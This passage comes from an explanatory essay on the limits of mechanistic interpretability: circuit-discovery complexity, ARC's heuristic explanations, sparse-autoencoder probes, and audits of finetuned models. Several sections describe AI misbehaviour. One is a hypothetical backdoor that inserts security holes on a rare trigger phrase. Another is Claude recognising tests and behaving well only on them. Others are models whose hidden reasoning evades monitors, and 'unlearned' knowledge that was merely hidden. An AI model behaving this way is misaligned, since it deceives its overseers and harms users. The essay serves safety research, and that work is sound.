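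They then analysed the chip as if it were a brain. They mapped the connections between transistors and looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen. They examined the average activity of whole regions and searched for a few patterns that summarised all the recordings. They also switched off the transistors one at a time to see which games would still start.

Some transistors turned out to be necessary for only one of the games, but none of them is specific to a game. Each is part of a general component, such as a circuit for adding numbers, which the games use differently. A neuroscientist might still have concluded from these results that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". The analyses found real patterns, including signs of the chip's clock, but they didn't show how the chip processes information.

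Interpretability researchers can see every weight in a network and change any activation, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, but this access doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in a microprocessor at every moment and disable any of them, and that was still not enough to explain how it worked.

Their result shows that these methods failed to find the chip's complete explanation, which engineers already have in terms of registers, adders and instructions. The same mistake is possible in language models, as Yavuz found with the neurons that seemed to store capital cities. The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* describes other "localization illusions", where an intervention ties a function to the wrong part of a network. It adds that changing weights outside the supposed location can alter the same output.

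Access helps more when researchers use it to test a specific algorithm. If they suspect that a group of transistors holds the sum of two numbers, they can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies in the group's state from another run. But they have to think of the adder first. The chip Jonas and Kording studied had a design that could have suggested the idea, whereas a trained network comes with no such design.

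### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even with the right kind of test, researchers have to decide which neurons to test. The exclusive-or network with the output h1 − 2·h2 shows why this can be difficult. For the input (1,1), the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 0. Ablating the first neuron changes the output to −2, and ablating the second changes it to 2. But ablating both leaves the output at 0, so the smallest circuit that reproduces the output on this input contains no neurons. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that both were needed.

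A search that can't test neurons one at a time may have to test combinations of them. A network with 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ subsets of neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and the number of subsets is about 138,000 digits long.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a clever method could avoid this search. They worked out how the time needed to answer many questions researchers ask about circuits grows with the size of the network. The networks were multilayer perceptrons, which consist of layers of neurons without attention.

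Deciding whether some circuit of at most k neurons matches the full network's output on a particular input is NP-complete. No method can do this quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Finding a small set of neurons to ablate or patch to change the output is hard in the same way. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder still, because even checking one candidate means ruling out a disagreement on every input.

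The usual workarounds don't help much. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for many of these questions, finding even an approximate answer is intractable. Many also stay intractable when certain features of the network or circuit are kept small.

These results describe the worst case. A method counts as slow even if it is slow only on networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the best route is also intractable in general. Trained networks may also be easier than the worst case. Arora and colleagues found a small, nearly perfect circuit for verb agreement without searching through combinations of neurons, but their approach can't show that no smaller circuit would work.

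*Trading places* reports that, in the worst case, fully understanding a circuit requires a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For the problems Adolfi and colleagues studied, the number grows this fast if researchers try every subset of neurons. A faster method that works for all networks is unlikely, but their proofs rule one out only if P and NP differ.

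Some useful questions about a large network are still easy to answer. Given two sets of inputs, researchers can quickly find every neuron that is active on all of the first set and none of the second, because they only have to run the network on those inputs. They can also quickly find a "quasi-minimal" circuit for one input, meaning a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so.

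The method for finding such a circuit is to put the neurons in any order and remove them from one end. If the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, there must be a point where removing one more neuron changes the answer from right to wrong. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping a half that contains such a change finds one in about 19 tests for a model with 458,752 neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain thousands of neurons that it doesn't need.

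Cryptography provides the best argument that an explanation could exist and be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn more in a reasonable time by reading its code than by running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, the original program would still be a good explanation of its outputs, but nobody could recover it. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble anything, so this is again a worst case. The Alignment Research Center plans to avoid it by recording structure as it forms during training, before it can become obscured.

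### Could AI agents do the work?

Research agents would help with the number of parts in a large network. Tigges and colleagues already use them to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions. If a model has a million neurons and an agent needs ten minutes for each, ten thousand agents working at once would finish in under 17 hours.

A million neurons, however, form about 500 billion pairs, and the same agents working at the same speed would need about 950 years to study each pair once. Groups of three or more would take far longer. Agents, like people, therefore need good guesses about which combinations matter, although they can try many more guesses.

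Agents might also find an explanation that is too long for anyone to read. People could ask about the parts that interest them, and the agents could answer by running new experiments. This would be useful, but each person would understand only a small part of the explanation and have to trust the agents about the rest.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center no longer requires that a person understand the explanation. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) states that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The explanation would be in a formal language, and an algorithm would use it to estimate some property of the network's behaviour, such as how often the network does something catastrophic.

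Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each condition holds once in a million inputs. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating each condition separately takes about 3 million runs in total.

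Compact proofs have to allow for every way that small errors could reinforce one another. The center's researchers instead want "heuristic explanations", which assume there is no hidden structure until someone points some out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. However, the conclusion might change when someone finds more structure.

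To judge such explanations, Hilton proposes surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

His example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. It outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, and the task is to explain why.

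| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each "true" is as surprising as a coin toss that lands heads, so the total is 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so knowing that the last gate is an OR makes each result less surprising. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise. The explanation in the last row adds that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other, so the two halves always give opposite answers and one of them must be true.

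This method also suggests when to stop looking. Hilton built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other half its opposite, so he knew it contained no further structure. In general, the search can stop once the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection behind the behaviour. ARC's researchers applied this standard to the 10-parameter network. However, the count depends on what one assumes. If the last gate could have been any of four kinds instead of two, noticing that it was an OR would have added 2 bits to the count.

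The center's broader conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The algorithm must work from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. A stronger version is that researchers could find the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

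The newest results come from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running them on any input. For a single ReLU neuron whose input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a one-line calculation gives an average activation of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating this to within about 1% by sampling would take roughly 21,000 samples.

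Deeper networks are harder because the activations stop following exact bell curves and depend on one another. Wu and colleagues' algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. The simplest statistics are each neuron's average and the correlations between pairs of neurons. More detailed versions also track how three or four neurons vary together.

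In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers the error was 10 to 100 times lower, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs with a typical error of less than 30%. Sampling would almost always have missed such events.

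These results also bear on the argument from length, because random weights have no exact description shorter than the weights themselves. Wu and colleagues derived a network's average behaviour from its weights even though the weights were incompressible. But an average doesn't explain any single output, and a random network hasn't learned anything that an explanation would need to cover.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. The current algorithm assumes that complicated dependencies between many neurons are small, but training can make particular ones important. There is also some evidence from small language models. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) reports that, for transformers with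 one to four layers, methods that examine the model's internals estimated the chance of rare outputs better than simple sampling.

The center has also started a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, with at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on its estimates for random networks. Trained networks remain harder. One of the center's researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the team doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

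## What can an incomplete explanation be relied on for?

Nobody has a complete explanation of a large language model, but researchers already draw conclusions from partial ones. How far they can trust those conclusions depends on the kind of claim. They can show that a model has a certain mechanism by finding it and checking that it does what they think, but to show that a model has no mechanism of a certain kind, they have to account for everything in it that could produce the behaviour.

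The name circuit is good evidence that GPT-2 small has attention heads that copy names, whatever its neurons contribute. Someone who had found only the main heads would have been wrong to conclude that nothing else copies names, because the backup heads can do so too. Claims that a mechanism is present can also be mistaken, as with the neurons that seemed to store capital cities, but a few well-chosen experiments can expose the mistake.

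### A mechanism that acts on one prompt in a million

Suppose a model writes safe code unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, in which case it adds a security hole. Researchers call a hidden rule like this a backdoor. The phrase appears in one prompt in a million. The logit difference between safe and unsafe code is 4 on ordinary prompts and −4 on prompts with the phrase, so the average over a million prompts is

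(999,999 × 4 − 4) / 1,000,000 = 3.999992

An account that leaves out the backdoor predicts 4 every time, which is wrong about the average by only two parts in a million. If an account covers 95% of the effect, the missing 5% is 25,000 times larger than that error. At 99.99% coverage, the missing 0.01% is still 50 times larger.

A model's loss can hide missing parts in the same way. Bushnaq points out that a sparse autoencoder could capture only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

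Testing more prompts raises the chance of finding the backdoor only slowly. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including the secret phrase, and a 95% chance requires about 3 million. If users sent the model 100 million prompts a day, about 100 of them would trigger the backdoor. An attacker who knew the phrase could trigger it at any time.

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it stays hidden on normal prompts, so ordinary text reveals little about it. *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to…* describes how to exploit this by training a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text. The second model never learns the backdoor, so the two models' activations match on harmless prompts and differ sharply on prompts that trigger it. This can catch a backdoor in use without explaining how it works, but it can't show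 in advance that a model has none.

Weights are a better place to look for a rare mechanism, because they contain it whether or not a prompt triggers it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) examines how finetuning (further training on a particular kind of data) has changed a model's weights. In tests on backdoored language models, the method detected every use of the backdoor. But looking at what changed can't reveal a harmful mechanism that the model had before finetuning.

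### Running only the part that researchers understand

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that anyone could rigorously prove that a model has no circuits for deception. Researchers might have missed them, and it is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough.

One reader replied that 99.9% could be enough if researchers ran only the part they understood. Any deceptive mechanism in the other 0.1% would then be gone, and nobody would have to examine the discarded part. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires an explanation accurate enough to replace the model. The transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues tested as a replacement was not nearly accurate enough.

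Others in the discussion doubted that the retained part would be as well understood as it seemed. The exact strengths of an autoencoder's features might carry information that isn't in their labels. A long list of rules that each make sense could also have unexpected effects in combination.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Partial explanations might still be good enough for practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. A dense linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation vector x and calculates

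score = w · x + b

Researchers trained two kinds of probe to detect harmful intent in prompts. Both flag a prompt if its score is high enough, but the sparse probe uses only a few autoencoder features. The researchers tested both kinds on jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

On new jailbreaks, the dense probes were nearly perfect, and the sparse probes, which used autoencoder features, did worse. The researchers had expected the sparse probes to do better, because a probe with only a few readable features would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns. If most harmful prompts in the training data happened to be long, for example, a dense probe might learn to flag long prompts.

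The team also noted that features which seem interpretable often stay off when they should be on. This is a particular problem when using a feature to rule something out. If a feature labelled "harmful intent" is on, that is some evidence of harmful intent, but if it is off, the prompt could still be harmful.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* had similar results. Probes that used autoencoder features performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve the collection's performance. Simple methods also did about as well as autoencoder-based ones at finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data.

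*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that it isn't clear whether researchers are getting better at understanding models unless they make measurable progress on a useful task. This is a fair standard for a safety tool but too strict for explanations in general. The account of the modular addition network is one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, even though it doesn't help anyone do addition.

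### From reverse engineering to measurable problems

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to working on safety problems with measurable results.

Their main example came from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well on them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a steering vector for this recognition. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

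The researchers did not need to know how Claude recognised tests to discover that its perfect score was misleading. The 8% rate is less certain. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the recognition, or lower, because changing activations can itself cause bad behaviour. The DeepMind team acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty. Hewitt found that one vector can have different effects at different strengths, and similarly recommends strong tests of what any intervention does.

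The team gave several reasons for its change of aim:

- Current models sometimes recognise tests, deceive or exploit flaws in their training, so researchers can study these behaviours directly.
- Most existing methods struggle with large models that reason at length or act as agents.
- Sparse autoencoders have errors that show no sign of disappearing.
- Networks compensate for ablated parts, which makes the results of ablations hard to interpret.
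- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

The team also regretted measuring its progress by the trade-off between the accuracy and sparsity of autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 improving without knowing what a smaller error would let anyone do. It now recommends starting with the simplest methods and choosing tasks whose results can prove researchers wrong, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

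### Objections to the change

People can get better at a measurable task without getting closer to the real goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it explicitly thinks "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a test and still miss a model that deceives more subtly. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change, considers this the main risk of the change. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that efforts to improve scores will crowd out efforts to understand.

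Another objection, raised by a reader in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that asking for results within ten years steers people away from work like Newton's and Darwin's, whose effects on the world they could not have predicted. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't ask others to stop working on it, so the disagreement is mostly about how many people should work on it.

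Cammarata is still pursuing the ambitious aim and thinks its prospects are much better than they seemed. Cammarata describes the retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood, and reports finding readable neurons in models with trillions of parameters. With readable neurons, researchers could use AI agents to study a network's own neurons at a large scale, instead of first training a second model to untangle them.

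If Cammarata is right, this would answer the objection about autoencoder errors and much of the concern about superposition. Networks would still compensate for ablations, and an agent's long series of actions would be no easier to explain. The new findings about neurons therefore weaken DeepMind's case against full reverse engineering, but several of its reasons still apply.

Explanations can also be useful in practice without being complete or even entirely right. Chris Potts, one of the critics of Cammarata's essay, lists examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. For example, the discovery of the attention heads behind induction helped researchers design better state space models, which are a different type of model. In such cases, engineers can test whether the new design works, so a gap in the explanation does little harm.

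### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could be used for tasks that researchers usually do with trained tools. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and J-lens results for their outputs. The neurons needed no further training or labelled examples.

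The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore the better choice for a familiar kind of harm, but neurons could be more useful for a new kind that has no collected examples yet. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

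Shone and Dunlap also looked for hidden behaviours in finetuned models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron before finetuning. Some of these models had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated text.

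Finetuning had reused functions that the neurons already had, so existing descriptions of those neurons could help an auditor work out what had changed. Comparing the model before and after finetuning helped auditors find the hidden behaviours, and some of the methods needed only the weights.

Models finetuned on a narrow subject may be unusually easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that such training strongly biases a model's activations, even in the first few words of random text. A problem that arose gradually during broad training might leave a much fainter trace, and there might be no clean earlier version to compare the model with.

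Shone and Dunlap's last experiment used public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on questions about these facts after the training, but most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A partial explanation is enough for this conclusion, because finding some of the facts in a model disproves the claim that it has forgotten them all. If a search found nothing, the facts might still survive elsewhere in the model.

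### Explanations as leads

Explanations that contain mistakes can still be useful if researchers can check them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Both copies were trained to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it.

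An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. The data itself confirmed the problem, so the finding no longer depends on whether the descriptions were accurate.

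The descriptions can be wrong; for a text about a historical dynasty, they might name a king the text never mentions. The team found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

The method also revealed cases in which Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often during actual tests than during conversations with real users, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

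The rebuilt vectors captured 60–80% of the variance in the originals. This was enough to produce useful leads, but a thought missing from a description could be in the part of the original vector that the description did not capture.

### One kind of evidence among several

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that looking inside models might let researchers systematically block all jailbreaks and identify what dangerous knowledge a model has. Both goals require near-complete coverage, because an attacker needs only one missed jailbreak.

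Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one, because a deceptive AI can easily say the right things, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda now thinks this argument holds tests of behaviour to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has serious gaps of its own. Neither approach looks likely to provide high reliability against an AI much smarter than people. Nanda is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did the research.

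Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways. Suppose one monitor reads a model's written reasoning and another checks its activations, and each misses 20% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, only 4% of dangerous actions get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 20% do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described probes as a "really boring technique" that works and could be part of such a combination.

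In 2025, Nanda considered reading models' written reasoning an easier way to improve safety than interpretability. That method now looks less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

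This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks. It now prioritises monitoring activations for misbehaviour that models don't mention and finding the causes of past incidents. A partial explanation can be enough to investigate a known incident, because the researchers know which behaviour to explain. Monitoring is harder, because researchers can measure a monitor's miss rate only on misbehaviour they already know about.
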